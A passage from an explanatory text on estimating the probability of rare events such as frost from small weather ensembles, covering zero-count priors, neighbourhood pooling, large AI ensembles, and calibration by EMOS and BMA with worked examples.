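With a 5% base rate given the weight of four members, the example night has a frost probability of 0.2/14, or 1.4%. The table compares the estimates for this count and two others.

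| Estimate | 0 of 10 members | 1 of 10 members | 0 of 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fraction | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Tukey's formula | 5.9% | 14.7% | 1.3% |
| Uniform prior (Laplace) | 8.3% | 16.7% | 1.9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 4.5% | 13.6% | 1.0% |
| 5% base rate, weight of 4 members | 1.4% | 8.6% | 0.4% |

The highest estimate for the example night is almost six times the lowest, so the prior matters more than the members. The prior's weight, s, should reflect how much the true chance of frost varies from night to night. The variance of a Beta prior is b(1 − b)/(s + 1), so a small s suits a place and forecast system where some nights are clearly dangerous and most are clearly safe. With b = 5% and s = 4, the chance of frost is below 1% on about 55% of nights.

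An archive can show whether that is realistic. In the earlier example of 1,000 nights with a 5.5% base rate, frost followed 3.5% of the zero counts from a perfect ten-member ensemble. A prior centred on 5.5% gives this figure if its weight is about 18 members. A weight of four members would give 1.6%, and Laplace's rule would give more than double the correct figure.

In a later journal paper with the same title, Katz and Ehrendorfer (2006) examined how the choice of estimate affects a user who must decide whether to pay for protection. With a small ensemble and a system of modest skill, the raw fraction could have negative economic value, so the user would have done better without the forecast. Its value sometimes even fell as the ensemble grew. A Bayesian estimate with a more plausible prior didn't show this odd behaviour. They also concluded that studies based on the raw fraction had exaggerated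 how much ensemble size matters.

A serious weakness of all these formulas is that they use only the count. The coldest member on the example night is 1.1 °C, so Laplace's rule gives an 8.3% chance of a minimum at or below 1.0 °C and the same 8.3% for −10 °C. Together, these estimates wrongly imply that the minimum can't fall between −10 °C and 1.0 °C. A base-rate prior gives a lower probability for −10 °C, because the station reaches −10 °C less often than 0 °C. But it would still give a 1.4% chance of frost if every member were ten degrees warmer, even though frost would then be less likely.

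### Zero counts in climate attribution

In climate attribution, the risk ratio is an event's probability with emissions divided by its probability without them, so a zero count in the runs without emissions makes the ratio infinite.

Adding imaginary members makes the ratio finite but nearly arbitrary. Suppose an event occurs in 10 of 100 runs with emissions and in none of 100 runs without. Laplace's rule adds one occurrence to each count and gives a ratio of 11/1, or 11. The Jeffreys prior adds half an occurrence to each and gives 10.5/0.5, or 21.

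Paciorek and colleagues instead recommend reporting a lower bound on the ratio, which is the smallest ratio that a statistical test would not reject, given the counts. A simplified version shows why the bound is finite. If a rare event is r times as likely with emissions as without, and both sets contain the same number of runs, each occurrence has a probability of about r/(1 + r) of being in the set with emissions. The probability that all ten occurrences are in that set is [r/(1 + r)]^10, which reaches 5% at r = 2.9. Smaller ratios make this outcome even less likely, so the researchers can report that emissions made the event at least 2.9 times as likely.

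Many attribution studies have measured uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing runs, with replacement, and calculates how much the estimate varies among them. The bootstrap fails when the count is zero because every new sample also contains zero events, so the estimate seems to have no uncertainty. Even when the count is not zero, some new samples may contain no events and give infinite ratios. Paciorek and colleagues found no statistical justification for discarding those samples.

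They tested ten methods on 100 combinations of ensemble size, event probability and true ratio, with 5,000 synthetic datasets for each. The bootstrap methods performed poorly. A method based on the likelihood ratio gave a bound in most cases, including those with a zero count, but its lower bound was above the true ratio too often, which would overstate the human influence. Two methods from medical statistics, Koopman's and Wang and Shan's, gave conservative lower bounds, sometimes lower than necessary.

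A weather forecaster has less use for such a bound, because someone deciding whether to protect an orchard tonight needs a single probability.

### Counting neighbours and earlier runs

A forecaster can enlarge the sample without running the model again by also counting freezing values at the grid points around the station. With ten members and 25 grid points, the count is out of 250. The resulting fraction estimates the chance of frost at a typical point in the neighbourhood, not the chance of frost somewhere in it.

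The method requires the weather at different points to vary largely independently, because otherwise the extra points add little information. It also requires the points to have the same chance of the event. These requirements conflict, because points farther apart are more independent but less likely to have the same chance of the event.

Craig, Puh and colleagues (2022), in *Distributions and convergence of forecast variables in a 1,000-member convection-permitting ensemble*, measured both effects in forecasts of thundery weather over Germany. Pooling a 45 km neighbourhood of 315 grid points improved estimates of average rainfall about as much as tripling the number of members. A standard formula for correlated samples explains why the gain was so small. For J points with an average correlation ρ between them,

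effective members = mJ/[1 + (J − 1)ρ].

A threefold gain from 315 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, and with that correlation, adding more points could not raise the gain much above three. If pooling tripled the ten members in the frost example, the 95% upper limit after a zero count would fall from 26% to 9.5%.

Pooling also introduced a bias. The chosen location lay at the edge of a region of frequent rain, so its neighbours included places with a higher chance of heavy rain, and the pooled estimates converged to a different value from the estimate based on all 1,000 members at the location itself. Craig and colleagues conclude that pooling works for scattered showers but not for smoother features such as fog. For temperature about 5 km up, they found no real benefit.

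Later slides by Craig, Tempest and colleagues, *Convergence of forecast probabilities with increasing ensemble size*, are more favourable to temperature. In their tests of ECMWF forecasts with neighbourhoods 108 to 468 km across, the effective ensemble size grew by about a quarter of the neighbourhood size. But that result is for the median temperature, and a neighbourhood hundreds of kilometres across is of little use for frost in one valley. Enough grid points on higher ground could also make a safe night look like a frost risk, so the forecaster should at least correct every point to the station's height before counting.

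Earlier runs are another source of members. The Met Office builds its 18-member UK ensemble from the runs of the last six hours. Pooling the members equally assumes that the older ones are as good as the new ones, but the older ones start from older observations and their errors have had longer to grow. Suppose none of the ten members in tonight's run forecasts frost, but one of ten did in the run six hours earlier. The pooled fraction is 1 in 20, or 5%, which is a sensible estimate if the two runs differ only by chance. If the later run included evening observations of approaching cloud, the earlier frost forecast is out of date.

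A forecaster can also weight successive runs by their past performance. ECMWF's *Combining ensembles and very high resolution single runs* (2005) illustrates this with the minimum temperature in Toulouse on 12 March 2004. Starting eight days ahead, the method used nine consecutive single forecasts to update the probability of each temperature by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the current probability of a temperature by the probability of seeing such a forecast when that temperature occurs, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Repeating this for each run treats the runs' errors as independent, but successive runs of one model often share errors, so the final distribution can easily become too narrow, which is dangerous for a rare event.

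### How fast the tails converge

The alternative to this borrowing is to run more members. Craig, Puh and colleagues used their 1,000-member ensemble to find out how many members are enough. They ran the model on a 3 km grid for days of heavy thunderstorms in May and June 2016. For several quantities, they drew smaller ensembles from it and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as the number of members, N, grew. According to statistical theory, the interval's width should eventually shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

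The ensemble mean followed this law with fewer than ten members, but the standard deviation needed up to 100. For the 95th percentile, 1,000 members were not enough to show the law clearly. The chance of more than 5 mm of rain in an hour at one grid point was also hard to estimate, because more than half of the samples with 40 or fewer members contained no such rain. These detailed results come from a single forecast.

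The slow start is consistent with the earlier formula for the standard error of a raw fraction, which holds for any number of members. In a small ensemble, the fraction can take only a few values, such as 0%, 2% or 4%. The width of a confidence interval for a rare event, unlike the standard error, therefore changes in jumps until the ensemble is large enough to contain several members with the event.

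*Convergence of forecast distributions in a 100,000-member idealised convective-scale ensemble* (Tempest, Craig and Brehmer, 2023) used a far simpler model to test much larger ensembles. The model has one horizontal dimension and three variables (wind, fluid height and rain), but it imitates how clouds grow, rain and collapse. With up to 100,000 members, the 1/√N law held for the mean, the variance and every tested quantile from 1% to 99%. The results for the 99.9% quantile were too variable to tell whether the law held there.

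How large the error is depends on how common values near the quantile are. For a large ensemble of n members, the standard error of the estimated quantile at probability p is

σ = √(p(1 − p)) / [√n f(q)],

where q is the true quantile and f(q) is the probability density there. In a thin tail, f(q) is small and the error is large. The table applies this to a normal distribution and gives the number of members that brings the standard error down to a tenth of the distribution's standard deviation.

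| Quantile | Members needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (median) | 160 |
| 5% | 450 |
| 1% | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 8,800 |

With a spread of 1 °C, a forecaster would need about 1,400 members to estimate, to within roughly 0.1 °C, the temperature threshold that has a 1% chance of being crossed. Estimating the probability itself takes more members. By Mackay and Jonathan's rule, a 90% interval whose upper end is about a quarter above its lower end requires a sample 200 times the return period, or 20,000 members for a 1% event.

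In the simple model, rare values also occurred between the extremes. Fluid height had two common ranges, one for clear and one for cloudy conditions, with few members in between, so quantiles in that gap were also hard to estimate. Small ensembles could appear to follow the 1/√N law there and still be wrong, because they had too few members to reveal the gap.

Fitting a distribution to the members may reduce the number needed. Tempest and colleagues found that a normal distribution fitted to 50 members estimated the sampling errors of the wind quantiles reasonably accurately, and far better than a method that assumed no shape. The same approach did badly for the two-peaked fluid height, because 50 members were too few to place the gap between the peaks correctly.

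### Thousands of members from AI models

*Huge Ensembles Part II* used a 7,424-member AI ensemble for summer 2023, started each day and run 15 days ahead on a quarter-degree grid. The researchers trained 29 versions of an AI model separately and ran each from 256 slightly different starting states. Each day's ensemble took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors. They chose this size because it takes about 7,000 draws from a normal distribution, on average, to get one that is four standard deviations from the mean. Getting one at five standard deviations would take around a million.

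In a ten-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 1,340 of the 7,424 ensemble members exceeded a threshold for extreme heat, which gives a probability of 18% with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 18.9%. A 58-member ensemble from the same system gave almost the same probability, 17%, but a much wider interval, from 8.6% to 28%. For temperature averaged over all land, ensembles with fewer than about 1,000 members put even the 10th and 90th percentiles too close to the centre of the distribution. Estimating the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles without bias took about 7,000 members.

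The CRPS, an overall score, improved by less than about 5% between 58 and 7,424 members. Tempest and colleagues cite a result that explains this small gain. The expected CRPS of a reliable ensemble with n members is (1 + 1/n) times that of an infinite ensemble. A reliable 50-member ensemble is therefore expected to score only 2% worse than an infinite one, even if it covers the tails poorly. A weather service that chooses its ensemble size by the CRPS will see little reason to add members, although a user worried about a 1% event has good reason to want more.

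In 3.5% of the warm cases that summer, the real temperature was higher than in any member of ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. The larger AI ensemble had a warm enough member in the vast majority of those cases. This doesn't show that the AI model was better, because sampling could account for much of the 3.5%. Even a perfect 50-member ensemble would have every member too cool in about 2% of all cases, and nearly all of those would be warm ones.

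Comparisons between ensembles of different sizes often favor the larger one partly because it has more members. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* compares a 90-member AI ensemble with a four-member physics-based ensemble, which can give only probabilities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the AI ensemble's lead comes partly from its size.

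AI can also generate extra members from a few existing ones. *SEEDS* (2023) used a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to turn two or four members of NOAA's 31-member ensemble into 16,384 members for a grid point near Lisbon during the July 2022 heatwave. Such a sample can fill in the tails smoothly, but all its information about that day comes from those few members. If they all miss a cold front, the generated members will probably miss it too.

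### What more members leave unchanged

Adding members reduces only sampling error. Tempest and colleagues note that errors in the model and in the starting state limit the accuracy of probabilities however many members there are. *CW3E's West-WRF 200-member Ensemble* (2024) evaluates a regional ensemble run by a weather research centre in California. The ensemble's rainfall forecasts for one and three days ahead had too little spread despite the 200 members. The spread grew too slowly and took about six days to match the typical error. This kind of fault is worst over the coming night or two, the period that frost warnings usually cover.

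The 7,424-member ensemble also had too many outliers, which are real values that fell outside the range of more than a few random resamples of the ensemble. At ten days ahead, where the ensemble's average spread was about right, slightly more than 1% of real values were outliers. For an ensemble consistent with reality, the figure would be about 0.1%. Four- and seven-day forecasts had more outliers. All 29 versions of the model learned from the same ERA5 data and used the same grid, so training more versions would not remove the errors they share.

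A huge ensemble can make a zero count more misleading. If frost occurs in none of 7,424 members, the 95% upper limit on the chance of frost is 0.04%, and Laplace's rule gives 0.013%. At a station in a frost hollow, the true chance could be a hundred times higher, and the confidence interval would not reflect this because it accounts only for sampling error.

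## Fitting a calibrated distribution and reading off the probability of freezing

Counting members uses only whether each one is at or below 0 °C. A forecaster can instead use all ten temperatures to estimate a predictive distribution for tonight's minimum, correct it with past forecast errors, and read off the probability of 0 °C or below. That probability can be well above 0% even when every member is above freezing, and it falls as the members get warmer.

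### From members to a distribution

In *Making use of the information in ensemble weather forecasts*, Jewson (2004) argued for this approach by comparing two ways of using an ensemble. In the first, a business converts each member into the quantity it cares about, such as money lost to bad weather, and treats the results as a sample of possible outcomes. In the second, a forecaster uses the members and past forecast errors to estimate a probability distribution, then discards the members.

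Jewson considers a business that will go bankrupt if the temperature drops below freezing in the next ten days, when the chance of a freeze is 1 in 100. He points out that an ensemble with not many more than 100 members will estimate this chance poorly. A fitted distribution gives a probability for any threshold, however unlikely. If the business needs individual scenarios, the forecaster can draw as many as needed from the distribution. Extra draws add no information about the weather, but they avoid the coarse steps in probability that come from counting a small number of members.

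Each ensemble member is a sequence of days, in which a cold Tuesday can lead to a cold Wednesday, but fitting a separate distribution for each night discards that link. If the chance of frost is 9% on each of two nights, the chance of frost on both could be anything from 0 to 9%. Someone whose losses depend on a run of freezing days needs to know where in that range it lies.

Jewson nevertheless counts correlation between days as an argument for fitting. Models do not forecast this correlation perfectly, and he considers it "very difficult, if not impossible" to correct it while keeping the members. A forecaster who models the whole sequence can also estimate the correlation from past errors. Fitting each night separately does not have this advantage, because it discards the members' sequences without modelling the correlation.

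### Why a fit needs fewer members

Suppose the ensemble is perfect, so that its members are draws from the same normal distribution as the weather. The forecaster estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from m members and calculates the probability p of falling below the threshold. Let z be the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and φ(z) the density of the standard normal distribution there. For a large ensemble, the estimated mean has a variance of σ²/m and the estimated standard deviation has a variance of about σ²/(2m). Carrying both errors through to the probability gives

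variance of the fitted probability ≈ φ(z)² (1 + z²/2)/m.

The variance of the raw fraction is p(1 − p)/m, where p is the probability of freezing and m is the number of ensemble members. The variance of the fitted probability also shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so the raw variance divided by the fitted variance is how many times as many members counting requires to be as precise as the fit.

| True probability | Relative standard error, 50 members counted | Relative standard error, 50 members fitted | Counted members needed to match the fit |
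|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 80 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.45 | 95 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.73 | 190 |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 1.1 | 760 |

Counting members needs an ensemble about 3.8 times as large as fitting a distribution does to estimate a 1% probability equally accurately, and about 15 times as large for a 0.1% probability. Fitting helps most for rare events because every member helps to estimate the mean and the spread, while hardly any members fall below freezing and add to the count. Even so, when the probability is 1%, a fit to 50 members has an error of about 73% of that probability.

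Tippett, Barnston and Robertson (2007), in *Estimation of Seasonal Precipitation Tercile-Based Categorical Probabilities from Ensembles*, made a similar comparison for seasonal rainfall. They calculated that for below-normal rainfall, the lowest of three equally likely categories, a probability estimated from a normal fit has a variance about 40% smaller than one estimated by counting members, so 24 fitted members are as good as 40 counted ones. For an event with a 10% probability, the variance is about 66% smaller. These figures assume that the forecaster already knows the standard deviation. By the formula above, the 66% reduction falls to about 38% if the forecaster has to estimate it too.

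In another test, on 79 climate model runs covering 53 winters, estimates from fitted distributions were generally more accurate than counts, although seasonal rainfall is further from a normal distribution than temperature is.

A fitted distribution can also have the wrong shape, an error that counting members avoids. Tippett and colleagues tested this by drawing members from a skewed gamma distribution and fitting a normal one. The fit was more accurate for ensembles of modest size, but counting was more accurate for large ones, because adding members does not correct a wrong shape. The error can be large in the tails. Their gamma distribution has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of about 1.4 and no values below zero, yet a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives values below zero a probability of 7.9%. It also gives values above 6 a probability of 0.2%, when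 the true probability is 1.7%.

On the example night, with a mean of 2.6 °C and a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, the fitted probability of frost is Φ(−2.6), or 0.5%. This treats both numbers as exact, although they come from only ten members. If the members really were draws from the right normal distribution, the correct calculation would use Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails that allows for the uncertainty:

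P(T ≤ x) = F₉((x − mean)/(s√(1 + 1/m))),

where s is the members' standard deviation and F₉ is the cumulative t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. This gives 1.8%, more than three times as much. Both figures still describe the model's world, in which the members have no bias and the right spread. To get a probability for the real station, the forecaster needs the archive.

### Ensemble model output statistics

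Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) combines the fit and the correction in one step. The predictive distribution is normal, with a mean and variance that depend on the ensemble's mean and variance:

T ~ N(a + b × ensemble mean, c + d × ensemble variance).

The coefficients a and b correct the mean. If the model is always 0.6 °C too warm, a = −0.6 and b = 1. The coefficients c and d, neither of which can be negative, correct the spread. The term c adds uncertainty that the ensemble spread doesn't capture, and d controls how much the forecast distribution widens as the ensemble spread increases. If the ensemble spread is unrelated to the size of the error, d comes out near zero and the variance is nearly the same every night.

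The forecaster starts with a training window, a set of recent nights for which the ensemble mean, ensemble variance and observed minimum are all available. A computer then searches for the four coefficients that would have given the best forecasts over the window, and the forecaster applies them to tonight's ensemble.

Gneiting and colleagues, who proposed EMOS, chose the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS. This is practical because the CRPS of a normal distribution has a simple formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ for an observation y,

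CRPS = σ { z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }.

The score penalises a forecast for being too narrow or too wide. Suppose one forecast distribution has mean 2.6 °C and standard deviation 1.0 °C, and another has mean 2.0 °C and standard deviation 1.5 °C. If the station records 0 °C, the first scores 2.04 °C and the second 1.28 °C. If it records 2.6 °C, the first scores 0.23 °C and the second 0.45 °C. Over a whole window, the search finds the width that balances the penalties for being too narrow on some nights and too wide on others.

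Maximum likelihood, the older way of choosing coefficients, is equivalent to minimising the logarithmic score. For a normal distribution, that score grows with the square of z, so a few bad misses can strongly influence the coefficients. Gneiting and colleagues found that maximum likelihood made the temperature forecasts too wide. Intervals that should have contained 66.7% of the readings contained 72.7%, compared with 68.6% when the coefficients were chosen by minimising the CRPS. The average CRPS of the two methods differed by less than 1%. If the true distribution has the assumed shape, both methods should give similar coefficients on a long archive, so a marked disagreement suggests that the shape is wrong.

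When the members come from different sources, as in the University of Washington ensemble, EMOS can give each its own coefficient in place of the single b. Some of these coefficients came out negative because the members were so similar that the regression could not separate their effects. Gneiting and colleagues therefore tried a version that allows no negative coefficients, which forecast equally well. Members that differ only by random perturbations have no individual track record, so Lakatos gives ECMWF's 50 perturbed members equal weight.

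A shorter training window adapts faster to the season but gives less steady coefficients. In tests on sea-level pressure with windows of 19 to 62 days, forecasts improved sharply up to about 30 days, stayed level until about 45 and then slowly got worse, probably because the model's bias changes with the season. Gneiting and colleagues chose 40 days and used the same window for temperature.

### The example night, corrected

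Suppose the archive for the example station gives a = −0.6, b = 1, c = 1.75 and d = 0.5. These are invented values, but unremarkable ones. They describe a model that is 0.6 °C too warm and an ensemble that has too little spread. The ensemble mean is 2.6 °C and its variance is 1.0, so

μ = −0.6 + 1 × 2.6 = 2.0 °C

σ² = 1.75 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.25, so σ = 1.5 °C

P(frost) = Φ((0 − 2.0)/1.5) = Φ(−1.33) = 9.1%.

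Making one correction at a time shows where the increase comes from.

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fit to the uncorrected members | 2.6 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.5% |
| Bias correction only | 2.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 2.3% |
| Spread correction only | 2.6 °C | 1.5 °C | 4.2% |
| Both corrections | 2.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 9.1% |

The spread correction matters more here than the bias correction, and together they raise the probability almost twentyfold. The probability is just as sensitive to errors in these corrections. Reducing the standard deviation from 1.5 °C to 1.2 °C roughly halves the probability of freezing, to 4.8%, although few users would notice that change in the width of a temperature forecast.

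The probability from the fitted distribution depends on how far the threshold is from the ensemble, whereas the adjusted counts gave the same probability for any threshold below the coldest member. The distribution gives a 25% probability of a minimum at or below 1.0 °C, 9.1% for 0 °C and 0.4% for −2 °C. If every member were ten degrees warmer, the probability of frost would be effectively zero.

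The coefficient d also lets the forecast respond to how much the members disagree. With the same ensemble mean, the probability of frost would be 15% if the members had a standard deviation of 2 °C and 7.2% if they had one of 0.5 °C. It is less certain that real forecasts gain much from this. Jewson reported that his research had found no material benefit from using the spread. For one pressure forecast in May 2000, Gneiting and colleagues estimated d as practically zero, because the correlation between the ensemble's variance and the squared error was only 0.11 over the preceding 40 days. The correlation over the whole six months was 0.33. Tippett and colleagues also found that ensemble variance had only a weak influence on seasonal rainfall probabilities. Forecasters should therefore estimate d from the archive and expect most of the improvement to come from a, b and c.

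For users who need whole sequences, Jewson describes a compromise in which the members are shifted and stretched to have the corrected mean and standard deviation. On the example night, the coldest member moves from 1.1 °C to −0.25 °C and the next coldest from 1.6 °C to 0.5 °C. One of the ten members is now below freezing, so counting members gives a probability of 10%, close to the 9.1% from the fitted distribution. The members keep their order and their histories, but the count can still only give probabilities in steps of 10%.

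The same problem returns if a forecaster turns the distribution back into a small ensemble. Gneiting and colleagues suggest taking evenly spaced quantiles, so the distribution gives a 1-in-51 chance of a value below the lowest of 50 new members. Any event with a probability below about 2% then gets a count of zero again. For a rare event, the forecaster should calculate the probability directly from the distribution. Standard software does this. For example, the documentation of an EMOS package for the statistical software R lists the probability of freezing as a use for its cumulative distribution function.

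### One distribution for each member

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps more of the ensemble's shape. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, place a small normal distribution, or kernel, around each corrected member and add the kernels up with weights. For members f₁ to fₘ, the probability of frost is

P(frost) = Σ wₖ Φ((0 − (aₖ + bₖfₖ))/σ), summed over all members k.

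The weight wₖ is the estimated probability that member k is the best forecast, and the weights add up to one. The forecaster finds aₖ and bₖ by ordinary regression on the training window. The EM algorithm then fits the weights and σ by alternating between estimating which member was best in each past case and updating the weights and σ to match. A final search adjusts σ to minimise the CRPS.

The variance of a BMA forecast is the sum of the variance between the corrected members and the kernel variance σ², which is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster knew which member was best. A raw ensemble includes only the variance between members, so its spread can be a useful guide to the likely error and still be too small.

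For the example night, each member gets a weight of one tenth and is lowered by 0.6 °C. The variance between the members is then 0.9 (this time dividing by ten), so a kernel variance of 1.35 gives the same total as EMOS, 2.25. The probability of frost is 8.9%, almost the same as the 9.1% from a single normal distribution. The coldest member, at 0.5 °C after correction, contributes more than a third of it.

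The two methods can differ widely when the members fall into groups. Suppose half the corrected members lie at 1 °C, because the sky clears, and half at 6 °C, because the cloud stays. With a kernel standard deviation of 1 °C, BMA gives a 7.9% chance of frost, and a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 9.7%. The chance of falling below −2 °C, though, is 0.07% with BMA and 2.1% with the normal distribution, which has to be wide enough to cover both groups.

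Raftery and colleagues describe a forecast for Packwood, Washington, in June 2000. Two members forecast about 11 °C and the other three forecast 17 to 19 °C, so the BMA distribution had two peaks. The station recorded about 19.5 °C, which was warmer than every member but inside the 90% interval. The members' weights ranged from 0.03 to 0.38. The member with the lowest weight had only the third-largest past error of the five, but it was so similar to two better members that it added almost no information.

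*Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (2013) applied both methods to Hungarian forecasts of temperature and wind speed. It describes EMOS as usually simpler and faster to compute, and BMA as more flexible because its distribution can have several peaks. With ten members and one peak, as on the example night, the choice hardly matters.

### The original tests in the Pacific Northwest

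The first large tests of both methods used the Washington ensemble's 48-hour temperature forecasts from 2000. EMOS used a 40-day window and BMA a 25-day one.

| Temperature forecast | CRPS | Readings inside the 66.7% interval | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected members | 2.07 °C | 28.7% | 2.55 °C |
| Members corrected for bias | 1.89 °C | 31.1% | 2.44 °C |
| EMOS | 1.61 °C | 68.6% | 5.43 °C |
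| BMA | 1.62 °C | 66.9% | 5.3 °C |

The first two CRPS values come from normal distributions fitted to the members. Scoring the members directly gives 2.13 °C and 1.95 °C. Fitting a normal distribution to a small ensemble therefore improved the score by only about 3%, while EMOS, which uses the archive of past errors, lowered the CRPS of the fitted forecast by 22%.

The corrected intervals were about twice as wide as the raw ones, but still far narrower than intervals based only on the long-run range of temperatures, which were 17.2 °C wide on average. The 90% BMA intervals contained 90.0% of the readings, which is encouraging for events with a probability of around 5% in either tail. That figure is slightly optimistic, because Raftery and colleagues had picked the 25-day window partly for its coverage on the same test data. Neither paper reports how well the methods did for a 1% event, and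 39 test days would be too few to judge that.

Correction could in principle make an already good ensemble worse. Raftery and colleagues tested this with simulated ensembles built so that their members had the right distribution. The 90% BMA intervals contained 91.7% of the outcomes, so correction did little harm.

### Evidence on freezing itself

Reading the probability of freezing from a corrected distribution is routine. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting in R* (Fraley, Raftery and colleagues, 2011) maps it across the Pacific Northwest for 31 January 2004 by evaluating the BMA distribution at 273.15 K, the freezing point, at every grid point. There is much less evidence that the resulting probabilities are right.

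The closest test is in *Probabilistic temperature forecasting with statistical calibration in Hungary* (Baran, Horányi and Nemoda, 2013), which applied BMA to an 11-member regional ensemble for ten cities in the winter of 2010–11, using a 33-day training window. For Debrecen, it plotted the forecast probability of freezing temperatures on each day from December to February, along with the days when they occurred. On most days no raw member was below freezing, even though freezing temperatures occurred. BMA gave much higher probabilities than the raw ensemble.

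Over all ten cities, the CRPS fell from 1.73 °C to 1.52 °C. Intervals meant to contain 83.3% of the readings contained 37.4% before correction and about 80% after. The average error of a single best forecast hardly changed, and the versions without bias correction scored best or equal best on the CRPS. The ensemble's problem was therefore almost entirely its spread, and correcting only the spread gave usable probabilities where the raw ensemble had given zero.

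The Debrecen plot has two limitations as evidence for the frost example. The forecasts started at 18:00 UTC and had a 42-hour lead time, so they were for midday, not the coldest part of the night. Baran and colleagues also gave no score for the freezing event. Higher probabilities look better on days that froze, but they would also look better if the method raised the probability every day. Only a comparison with days that stayed above freezing can show whether the new probabilities were too high.

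*Probabilistic prediction of the time to hard freeze using seasonal weather forecasts* (2022) addresses a question closer to a grower's. It starts from seasonal forecasts issued on 1 October and corrects their daily temperatures from a one-degree grid to a scale of 1 km. After correction, the observed temperatures ranked in the middle of the ensemble on average at every study location, at lead times of up to 90 days. This supports the temperature forecasts in general, but a good average rank can hide errors in the cold tail.

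No published study seems to compare Brier scores for the raw fraction and the calibrated probability of freezing at a station. The case for the calibrated probability therefore rests on better scores for the whole temperature distribution, the known lack of spread in raw ensembles, and the Debrecen plot. A forecaster with a few years of records can easily make the comparison for one station, and should do so before relying on the result.

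### Correcting AI forecasts

These methods use only the forecasts and the observations, so they work the same way whether the forecast comes from equations or an AI model. Kocsis and Baran showed in a comparison of wind forecasts that AI ensembles need them too.

In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a post-processing system built for physics-based models needs changes to work with an AI model. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology already ran IMPROVER, the Met Office's post-processing system, on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. They applied it unchanged to single (non-ensemble) forecasts from ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, and checked temperature, dew point and wind speed at 569 Australian stations from April to July 2024.

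Unlike EMOS, IMPROVER assumes no particular distribution. It first subtracts each grid point's average error over the previous 30 days, then converts the forecast into probabilities of exceeding a series of thresholds. For an ensemble, each probability is the share of members above the threshold. A single forecast would give only 0 or 1, so the system uses "fuzzy thresholding", which assigns a value between 0 and 1 according to how far the forecast is from the threshold. Finally, it compares past forecast probabilities with observed frequencies, in seven bins for each threshold, and adjusts the new probabilities to match.

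Correction improved the AI forecast about as much as the physics-based ones. In some cases, a corrected forecast was as accurate as an uncorrected one made more than a day closer to the event. For temperature in the first few days, the corrected AI forecast had a CRPS similar to that of the corrected 50-member ensemble, although it started from a single run. Adding the AI forecast to a blend of the two physics-based ones improved the blend significantly.

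The study provides less evidence about rare events, because the researchers checked calibration at thresholds near the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the observations, and the period included no Australian summer. They also note that a blend of calibrated forecasts is not, in general, calibrated, so a forecaster who averages several frost probabilities should calibrate the average as well.

Other recent work uses EMOS itself. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues fitted a normal EMOS distribution to both the Met Office's global ensemble and ECMWF's AI ensemble, separately for each site and lead time, before combining them. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses EMOS as the baseline for a newer method on three ensembles that are wholly or partly AI. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026),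 a study of record-breaking heat, includes ECMWF's ensemble among its benchmarks, both raw and after EMOS.

The last two studies check temperatures on a grid rather than at weather stations, where the spread is harder to get right. Trotta and colleagues used a gridded analysis with a spacing of about 4 km for their correction, but still found some bias at the stations. For frost at one place, the training data should come from that place.

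### Quantities other than temperature

A normal distribution suits temperature because it is symmetric and has no upper or lower limit. Wind speed cannot be negative and rainfall is often exactly zero, so for these quantities the forecaster follows the same procedure with a different distribution.

| Quantity | Distribution | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, pressure | normal, or a mixture of normals | EMOS, BMA |
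| Wind speed | mixture of gamma distributions | BMA |
| Wind gusts | logistic distribution cut off at zero | EMOS |
| Rainfall | gamma mixture with a separate probability of no rain | BMA |
| Rainfall | extreme-value distribution, censored at zero | EMOS |

Truncating a distribution at zero removes the negative part and scales up the rest so that it still adds up to one. Censoring assigns the probability of all negative values to zero itself, which gives the chance of no rain. For example, if the underlying normal distribution has a mean of 1 mm and a standard deviation of 2 mm, censoring gives a 31% chance of no rain. Fraley and colleagues show a real BMA forecast of this kind for Port Angeles, Washington, with a 47% chance of a dry day.

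The exact shape of the distribution fitted to temperature matters little near the middle and more in the tail. A logistic distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives an 8.2% chance of frost on the example night, against 9.1% for the normal. For −4 °C, it gives about 0.07%, some 20 times the normal's probability. The probability of an ordinary frost is therefore easier to estimate than that of a record cold night, for which normal tails can be badly wrong.

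Vannitsem and colleagues consider it a limitation that these methods require choosing a distribution, which often requires elaborate fine-tuning or mixtures of several distributions. The alternatives they review include estimating selected quantiles directly and building the forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases. These alternatives avoid the risk of assuming a distribution with the wrong shape, but they need more data, especially for rare outcomes.

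### How the fit fails

A fitted probability of 9.1% depends on four uncertain coefficients. Suppose the forecaster estimates them from 40 independent nights at one station. With forecast errors of about 1.5 °C, the average error over 40 nights has a standard error of 1.5/√40, or 0.24 °C. Moving the corrected mean by that much in either direction changes the probability of frost from 9.1% to 6.8% or 12%. The uncertainty in the standard deviation has an effect of similar size. If the nights come from a spell of similar weather, they are not independent and these uncertainties are larger.

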